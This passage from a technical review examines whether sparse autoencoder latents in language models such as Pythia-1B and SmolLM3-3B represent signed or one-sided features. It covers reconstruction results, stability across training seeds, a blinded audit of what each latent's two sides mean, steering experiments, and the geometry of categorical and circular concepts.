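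The training setup also differed in ways unrelated to sign. Wieciech and colleagues chose the initial size of the dead zone separately for each site. On the MLP output of Pythia-1B, with 32,768 latents, the signed autoencoder had an $R^2$ of 0.741 and the Gated SAE 0.711. With a much smaller initial dead zone, the signed autoencoder reached only 0.715, so most of its advantage over the Gated SAE depended on this setting. A useful control would be a nonnegative autoencoder whose gate starts with a comparable threshold. AbsTopK, which is also signed, had no dead latents at this site but scored 0.666. The gap in $R^2$ between the two signed designs was therefore larger than the gap between the signed autoencoder and the Gated SAE.

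The signed autoencoder with 32,768 latents failed on the residual stream of SmolLM3-3B. Its average $R^2$ was −0.006, slightly worse than always predicting the mean. According to the training records, the collapse usually started within a few steps of when training of the initially frozen thresholds began. Changing the length of the frozen phase didn't help. Resetting a dead latent's thresholds whenever the training procedure revived it did help, and no run with these resets collapsed. The published runs with 16,384 latents used resets at this site and the wider ones didn't, so the collapse can't be attributed to width alone. It is an optimisation problem and isn't evidence about whether the features are signed.

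### Latents used on both sides

Wieciech and colleagues also counted how many signed latents were active on both the positive and negative sides, with at least 32 tokens on each. The share ranged from 0.039 to 0.767 across sites and widths. They call it a measure of how the autoencoder uses its capacity and warn against reading it as the share of features that are signed.

The share can be too high because two unrelated features may use the same latent, one on its positive side and the other on its negative side. Suppose two equally common features are never active together, and the cosine of the angle between their directions is $c \le 0$. If one signed latent represents both, the best shared direction loses a fraction $(1 + c)/2$ of their squared length on average. The loss is zero for exactly opposite directions, a quarter for directions 120 degrees apart and a half for orthogonal ones.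 An autoencoder with too few latents may combine features this way despite the loss. Wieciech and colleagues had the two sides of latents judged blind and found that clear opposites in meaning were rare.

The share can also be too low, because a signed feature that is almost always positive might not reach 32 tokens on its negative side, or because the autoencoder might use two latents for a feature that needs only one. The lowest value, 0.039, comes from the configuration that collapsed.

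The choice of autoencoder has a large effect too. The table compares two signed autoencoders with 16,384 latents, trained on the same activations.

| Site | Sign-Aware Gated SAE | AbsTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B, MLP | 0.283 | 1.000 |
| Pythia-1B, attention | 0.141 | 0.902 |
| Pythia-1B, residual | 0.481 | 1.000 |
| SmolLM3-3B, MLP | 0.767 | 1.000 |
| SmolLM3-3B, attention | 0.322 | 1.000 |
| SmolLM3-3B, residual | 0.082 | 1.000 |

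If the share measured a property of the language model, the two columns should be similar. A stricter criterion even reverses the order of the sites. Wieciech and colleagues took the 64 latents with the strongest activations and counted those whose peak on the weaker side was at least a third of the peak on the stronger side. They found 12 on Pythia-1B's attention output, where few of all latents were active on both sides, and at most one on SmolLM3-3B's MLP output, where most latents were active on both sides.

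### Whether another run finds the same dictionary

Before treating a dictionary as a list of the model's true factors, we would at least want a second training run to find the same directions. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK autoencoders on layer 7 of GPT-2 that differed only in their random seed. They counted a latent as reappearing in another run if that run's dictionary contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the other runs, but most latents reappeared either in nearly all runs or in almost none.

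Removing the stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as punctuation and fragments of words.

Whether a latent reappears when an autoencoder is retrained with a different seed depends on the training settings. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia-70M with three seeds and counted a latent as stable if it had a match in both other runs. After a billion tokens, about 64% of latents were stable with 64 active at a time, 56% with 128, and only 3% with 256. Stability also increased with longer training. Among latents that matched in either all or none of the other runs, the stable share rose from 15% after 50 million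 tokens to 76% after a billion. All runs saw the data in the same order, which probably made matches more likely. Lim and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Paulo and Belrose that two autoencoders for Llama 3 8B shared only about 30% of their features.

These studies used nonnegative codes. Nelson and colleagues compared signed and nonnegative codes and found that signed dictionaries were more stable across training runs. On Pythia-160M, the average similarity of matched directions was 0.873 for AbsTopK (signed) and 0.813 for TopK (nonnegative). Two AbsTopK runs also agreed more on which latents were active, with an overlap of 0.631 compared with 0.398 for TopK.

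Nelson and colleagues tested four variants. One adds a penalty that keeps the directions of latents that are active together close to orthogonal, and another combines this penalty with the five-step encoder. On both Pythia-160M and DINOv2, the two variants with the lowest reconstruction errors had the least stable dictionaries. Reconstruction error is therefore a poor guide to which dictionary is closer to the true factors.

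A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes either. Nelson and colleagues prove that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct equally well and still activate different latents. They also prove that two runs must produce nearly the same dictionary and codes, up to order and sign, if the reconstruction error is small, the latents' directions are close to orthogonal wherever the data combine them, and the latents occur in sufficiently varied combinations. Even then, the features the runs agree on may not be the ones the model uses.

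Cui and colleagues prove that a nonnegative code recovers the true features when those features are one-sided. The proof applies in the limit of extreme sparsity, where at most one feature is active at a time. In this limit, the solution is also unique if there are exactly as many latents as features. Autoencoders for language models are far from this limit because they typically use dozens of latents per token.

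Agreement between runs can't show whether the features are nonnegative, because all the runs have the same sign constraint and may merge or split the features on a line in the same way.

It may not make sense to ask whether unstable latents, which differ between runs, are one-sided. Gerasimov and colleagues found that together these latents span much the same subspace in every run. The axes within that subspace seem to vary from run to run, much as whitening leaves the final rotation undetermined. A coefficient that is never negative along one axis can take both signs along another, so any test for one-sidedness should start with the latents that reappear in every run.

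## Whether the two sides of a direction are opposites in meaning and effect

Reconstruction error can't tell us whether a signed latent represents one signed feature or two unrelated features on the same line. For that, we have to look at what the latent responds to and what it does to the model's output. A truly signed feature should pass three tests:

- **Meaning:** the texts on its two sides form an opposition that we can name, such as male and female.
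- **Effect:** pushing the activation one way and then the other changes the model's output in opposite ways.
- **Shared direction:** both sides lie on one line through the feature's neutral value.

### Male and female as one direction

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) makes the best-known mathematical case for signed concepts. The paper models the last step of a language model, which turns a context vector $\lambda$ into probabilities for the next word. Each word $y$ has a vector $\gamma(y)$, and its probability is proportional to $\exp(\lambda^\top\gamma(y))$.

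A concept such as male⇒female consists of word pairs that differ only in that respect, like "man" and "woman" or "king" and "queen". It has a linear representation if the difference vectors of all its pairs are positive multiples of one vector $\bar\gamma$. Then

$$\log\frac{P(\text{queen})}{P(\text{king})} = \lambda^\top\big(\gamma(\text{queen}) - \gamma(\text{king})\big) = \alpha\,\lambda^\top\bar\gamma, \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

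The projection of the context onto $\bar\gamma$ is positive if the model gives "queen" a higher probability than "king", negative if it gives "king" the higher probability, and zero if the two are equally likely.

Adding a second vector $\bar\lambda$ to the context's vector changes the model's preference without affecting other concepts. The first vector is a reading direction and $\bar\lambda$ is a writing direction, and the two generally differ. Park and colleagues show that they coincide after a suitable change of coordinates, which in practice means whitening the word vectors. This assumes that concepts that can vary independently of each other are uncorrelated across the vocabulary.

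They tested 27 concepts in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 model, including verb forms, plurals and pairs of languages. For every concept except thing⇒part, the difference vectors of held-out pairs pointed much more consistently in the concept's direction than those of random pairs. The French⇒Spanish direction also separated French from Spanish Wikipedia text, with negative values for French and positive values for Spanish. When they pushed the model's representation of "Long live the" in the male⇒female direction, "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. All the published pushes are in the positive direction, although the theory predicts that negative pushes have the reverse effect.

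These results show that the contrast between male and female has a consistent direction, but not that gender is a signed feature. Suppose "king" is stored as royalty and "queen" as royalty plus a one-sided female feature $f$, so that the difference is $f$. If "king" also has a one-sided male feature $m$, the difference is $f - m$. If gender is instead a signed feature $g$, the difference is $2g$. All pairs share one direction in each case, so we can't use the differences to tell which case holds. Liu and Han's decomposition, in which "queen" had a prominent female component and "king" had no male counterpart, looks most like the first. The signed log-odds don't help either, because log-odds are signed for any two words, even unrelated ones such as "king" and "cheese".

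The word vectors don't have a fixed origin, since adding the same vector to all of them leaves every probability unchanged. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) argues that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If we treat representations that differ only by a shift as the same, the question of whether a feature is one-sided has no answer.

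The method also requires pairs of single tokens. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that a concept like truthfulness has no such pairs, and that one pair can differ in several concepts at once. The 2023 paper leaves out the intermediate layers, where researchers usually train sparse autoencoders.

### AbsTopK's example and its steering results

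Zhu and colleagues looked for signed concepts in those layers with AbsTopK, their autoencoder with a signed code. They wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and found a latent that was positive for "man" and negative for "woman". This latent passes the meaning test for the pair. But it is one selected example, and we would need to test neutral words such as "person" to see whether a value of zero means no gender.

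They also used latents to steer Qwen3-4B and Gemma 2 2B towards refusing harmful requests. HarmBench measures safety on such requests, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, measures how much general ability remains after steering. Higher scores are better on both. The comparison includes difference-in-means, a supervised method that subtracts the average activation without a concept from the average activation with it.

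| Model and layer | Test | Unsteered | JumpReLU | TopK | AbsTopK | Difference-in-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 18 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 79.1 | 78.2 | 81.3 | 80.6 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.0 | 75.2 | 75.9 | 75.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, 20 | HarmBench | 17.0 | 78.5 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.0 |
| | MMLU | 77.3 | 75.7 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 12 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.5 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 70.8 |
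| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.8 | 49.1 | 51.3 | 51.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B, 16 | HarmBench | 19.0 | 69.8 | 70.2 | 71.7 | 72.0 |
| | MMLU | 52.2 | 48.2 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 50.8 |

Most of the gaps between methods are small. Every method raises the HarmBench score by at least 50 points, and AbsTopK beats the better of the two nonnegative autoencoders by only 0.4 to 2.2 points. Its advantage on MMLU is 0.7 points for Qwen3-4B and more than 2 for Gemma 2 2B, which is the clearest difference in the table. Difference-in-means is within a point of AbsTopK everywhere and beats it on HarmBench in three of four cases. The table has no error estimates, but if each HarmBench score came from 400 requests, its standard error would be about 2 points.

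Steering towards refusal pushes the model in only one direction, so it doesn't test whether the opposite push has the opposite effect. It also doesn't require a signed code. Zhu and colleagues steer by fixing a latent at a chosen value, and they note that a negative value suppresses a concept even in a conventional autoencoder, whose encoder never produces negative values.

AbsTopK's most consistent advantage was on spurious correlation removal. The test is to train a classifier on biased data, for example only male professors and female nurses, and then try to remove the bias by deleting latents. AbsTopK had the best score in all eight comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.07 on a scale where 1 is full removal. But as with sparse probing, some of this advantage could come from each signed latent covering two directions. Wieciech and colleagues chose not to use this test because a 2026 audit had questioned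 its reliability.

### A blinded audit of meaning

Wieciech and colleagues designed the Sign-Aware Gated SAE so that a single latent could represent an axis such as "pressure too high" versus "pressure too low". To check whether such latents exist, they sampled 25 latents from each of the six sites in Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B, 150 in total, all active on both sides. They fixed the random seed before looking at any texts and spread the sample over latents with different firing rates and degrees of balance between the sides.

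Two language models independently judged how the two sides of each latent were related. For each side, they received 12 passages, 8 with the strongest activations and 4 chosen at random from the other active ones. The passages had the activating token highlighted but included no labels or activation strengths. The order was randomized separately for each model, and so were swaps of the two sides. Each model first described each side, then classified the pair as opposites, in the same domain but not opposites, unrelated, or unclear.

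The judges also received several kinds of control items without knowing which they were:

- 30 random pairings of sides from different latents;
- 30 signed latents from AbsTopK;
- 30 pairs of latents from a nonnegative Gated SAE, matched so that their directions were as close to opposite as possible;
- 12 items in which both sets of passages came from the same side of one latent;
- 10 items with a known answer.

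The judges reached a consensus on 135 Sign-Aware latents and called only 2 of them oppositions (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%), not significantly more than the 0% for random pairings. They called the two sides unrelated for 64% of these latents, compared with 65% for random pairings, 59% for AbsTopK and 63% for the Gated pairs. Opposition was rare for every method. One opposition, in Pythia-1B's residual stream, had concrete, countable plural nouns on one side and abstract ones on the other, and both judges independently described it that way.

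The judges were imperfect. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.50, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, and they called the two sets related in only 75% of the items where both came from the same side. However, both recognised all four clear oppositions among the items with known answers, so they could identify obvious oppositions. A bigger limitation is that both judges found both sides at least partly interpretable in only 36% of the latents. Even among these, about 54 latents, the rate of opposition is around 4%.

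### Pushing latents both ways

For the same latents, Wieciech and colleagues tested the effect on the model's output. They changed one latent at a time from its actual value $a_i$ to a chosen value $a^*$, which changes the activation to

$$x' = x + (a^* - a_i)\,d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the latent's dictionary direction. They used seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive within the latent's usual range, in 12 held-out contexts where the latent was active. Of the 150 latents, 146 entered the evaluation.

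Let $u_+$ and $u_-$ be the vectors of changes in the log-probability of every possible next token at the most positive and the most negative value, respectively. The sign-consistency score is $-\operatorname{corr}(u_+, u_-)$. It is 1 if the two values have exactly opposite effects and −1 if they have the same effect.

| Tested | Share with unrelated sides | Mean sign-consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-Aware Gated SAE latents | 64% | 0.52 to 0.97 |
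| AbsTopK latents | 59% | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Near-opposite pairs of Gated SAE latents | 63% | −0.71 to −0.38 |
| Random control | 65% | −0.49 to −0.35 |

The random control for the last column is a push of the same size in a random direction, forwards and backwards. The Sign-Aware latents had an average score of 0.83. In Pythia-1B, the average was 0.97 for the MLP output, 0.92 for the attention output and 0.96 for the residual stream. In SmolLM3-3B, the averages for the same sites were 0.80, 0.52 and 0.80. The effect also changed steadily with the size of the push, with an average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of 0.75 to 0.99, depending on the site. Side effects on the model's loss were small, with a median of about 0.0003.

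To interpret the score, we can split the response into a part $o$ that reverses with the push and a part $e$ that doesn't, so that $u_+ = e + o$ and $u_- = e - o$. If the two parts are uncorrelated,

$$-\operatorname{corr}(u_+, u_-) = \frac{\operatorname{var}(o) - \operatorname{var}(e)}{\operatorname{var}(o) + \operatorname{var}(e)}.$$

A score of 0.83 then means that the reversing part accounts for about 92% of the variation. A score of −0.4, typical of random directions, means that it accounts for 30%. Pushing the model either way along a random direction mostly disrupts it, and the disruption looks similar in both cases.

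Driving the two nonnegative latents of a Gated pair in opposition did no better than the random control. Wieciech and colleagues conclude that such a pair doesn't form one axis, whereas a single signed latent does. But if the two directions had been exactly opposite, driving them this way would have moved the activation back and forth along one line, as with a signed latent, and we would expect a similar score. So even the best-matched pairs were probably far from opposite. This is some evidence against signed features, since each would need two opposite latents, but it is weak because most of this autoencoder's latents were dead and training could have missed the pairs.

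A useful control would be to push a single Gated latent both ways, including below zero. If this also scored about 0.8, the score would reflect using one direction instead of two, not whether the latent's code is signed.

### How the effects can be opposite when the meanings are not

Suppose a latent responds to video games on its positive side and to cheese on its negative side. If later layers respond linearly to this direction, a positive push makes words about games more likely and words about cheese less likely, and a negative push does the reverse. The latent gets a perfect sign-consistency score, but no judge would call games and cheese opposites. At the end of the model, the scores for all words are linear in the activation (ignoring the final normalisation), so the two sides of every direction have exactly opposite effects on these scores, whether or not their meanings are opposite.

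The choice of contexts also raises the score. The latent was always active at the start, so one of the pushes weakened what was already there. Suppose later layers read games and cheese separately, each through its own ReLU, with equally strong effects. If cheese is active at strength 1 and the extreme values are −2 and 2, the negative push raises cheese words by 1, while the positive push lowers them by 1 and raises game words by 2. The score is then $1/\sqrt5 \approx 0.45$, and it can't exceed 0.71 for any starting strength. In a context without either topic, it would be close to zero. Most sites scored above 0.71, so later layers probably read these directions roughly linearly, at least within the tested range. This doesn't show whether the two sides belong to one concept.

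Training rewards a signed autoencoder for combining features that rarely occur together and have nearly opposite directions, whatever they represent, so it gives no reason to expect the two sides to be opposites in meaning. As we saw with antipodal pairs, training similarly favors networks that store unrelated sparse features in nearly opposite directions. Wieciech and colleagues say in hindsight that the audit's result should be expected from the training objective.

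The evidence therefore supports the claims that one signed latent can serve as a control in both directions and that it uses the dictionary efficiently. It doesn't support the claim that such a latent usually represents a concept with two poles, because the two sides of a typical signed latent look like separate features. This favours one-sided features, but the audit doesn't show that language models have no signed features. In a synthetic test by Wieciech and colleagues with 16 pairs of exactly opposite features in a plane, a signed latent cleanly represented fewer than 5% of the pairs once two or more were active at a time. A plane is extremely crowded for 16 pairs, but their language-model autoencoders had about 64 latents active at once, so some real oppositions could have been scattered over several latents.

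### The strongest latents

The table gives Wieciech and colleagues' counts of two-sided latents among the 64 strongest for all six sites, in the autoencoders with 32,768 latents. As before, a latent is two-sided if its weaker peak is at least a third of its stronger one.

| Model | MLP output | Attention output | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1B | 0 or 1 | 12 | 5 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0 or 1 | 3 | 0 or 1 |

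Only about 20 of the 384 latents were two-sided, mostly at the attention sites. Their examples were selected and not blinded, and an AI assistant wrote the descriptions. In one two-sided latent, from Pythia-1B's attention output, the positive side responds to groups campaigning for education reform and the negative side to media owned by Rupert Murdoch and to corporate sales language. The two sides of this latent, the paper's motivating case, seem more like neighbouring topics than opposites. Another latent separates the ends of sentences in expository prose from the middle of dialogue, which is closer to a real contrast.

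Many of the other strong latents were clearly one-sided. For example, one responded right after the marker between two documents. The sign of such a latent is arbitrary, and the published examples include some that are only positive and some that are only negative.

Whether the two sides of a latent share a direction remains largely untested. Wieciech and colleagues found that the positive and negative sides of their latents need nearly the same rescaling, with medians within 0.05 of each other at every site. But the choice of which side to call positive is arbitrary, so we would expect the medians to agree even if the two sides of each latent were quite different. A better test would estimate a direction for each side separately. For example, it could use texts about hot weather for one side and cold weather for the other, and measure both relative to texts where temperature plays no role.

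### Concepts without an opposite

Many concepts have no natural opposite. For example, "not about an animal" isn't the opposite of "about an animal" in the way that female is the opposite of male. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025) extended the 2023 theory to such concepts.

They require that pushing the context towards "animal" make animal words more likely without changing the relative odds among animal words, such as "tiger" against "dog", or among other words, such as "flower" against "car". All animal words must therefore have the same projection onto the direction, and all other words must share a lower one. Since the word vectors have no fixed origin, we can set the lower value to zero, which makes the concept a one-sided, on-off feature with a definite size.

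A concept with several values, such as mammal, bird, reptile and fish, gets one vector per value. Park and colleagues represent the whole concept by the convex hull of these vectors, typically a tetrahedron when there are four values. Gender, with the values male and female, has two vectors, and the signed direction from 2023 is the difference between them.

If $k$ values are equally far apart and we measure from their centre, the cosine between any two of their vectors is $-1/(k-1)$. For two values it is −1, so the vectors are exact opposites and one signed latent can represent both. For three values it is −1/2 and for four −1/3, so no single line contains all the vectors. A nonnegative code can represent them with one latent per value. A signed code can represent three values with two latents, but if the first two values are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the third is (−1, −1), and the negative side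 of either latent has no meaning on its own.

Park and colleagues tested the theory on Gemma and LLaMA-3 with more than 900 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. They found the geometry it predicts for hierarchies, in which the vector for "animal", for example, is orthogonal to the difference between the vectors for "mammal" and "animal". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the same polytopes and orthogonality appear practically everywhere, even where they shouldn't. The objection is serious at least for the polytopes, since almost any four points in a high-dimensional space form a tetrahedron.

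In reply, Park reported that when a control split the data used for estimating the vectors, orthogonality disappeared for shuffled word vectors but remained for the real ones. On the polytopes, Park argued that the contribution was to give the vectors a size, and that in theory the words of each category should cluster at the corners. Clustering is the more informative prediction, because arbitrary points wouldn't show it. It also has a precedent in image classifiers and similar networks, whose categories converge to the corners of a simplex at the final layer, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026).

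### Features that need more than one dimension

The values of some features have an order or a distance between them, so a list of separate values doesn't fully describe these features. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) therefore defines a feature as a set of values together with a distance. An on-off feature has a single value, the values of a hierarchical feature form a tree, and those of a continuous feature can form an interval. The paper's examples are colours, years and dates.

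The circle of weekdays shows why a signed scalar can fail to represent a feature. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* finds that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use such circles to calculate with days and months, for instance to work out which day comes two days after Monday. If the seven days are evenly spaced and we measure along the axis through Monday, with Monday at 1, then Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62, so the axis can't distinguish them.

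Pushing in a fixed direction doesn't have a consistent effect either. A push at right angles to that axis can move Monday towards Tuesday, but it moves Thursday, on the far side of the circle, back towards Wednesday. Moving every day forward requires rotating the whole circle.

A nonnegative autoencoder can reconstruct the days of the week with seven latents, one per day. A signed code would not reduce that number, because no two of seven evenly spaced points on a circle are opposite. Twelve evenly spaced months form six opposite pairs, such as January and July, so six signed latents would be enough. A judge might reasonably call January and July opposites, and changing the latent's value could move the model from one towards the other. But neither code would show that February is next to January. We could learn that only from the angles between the latents' directions.
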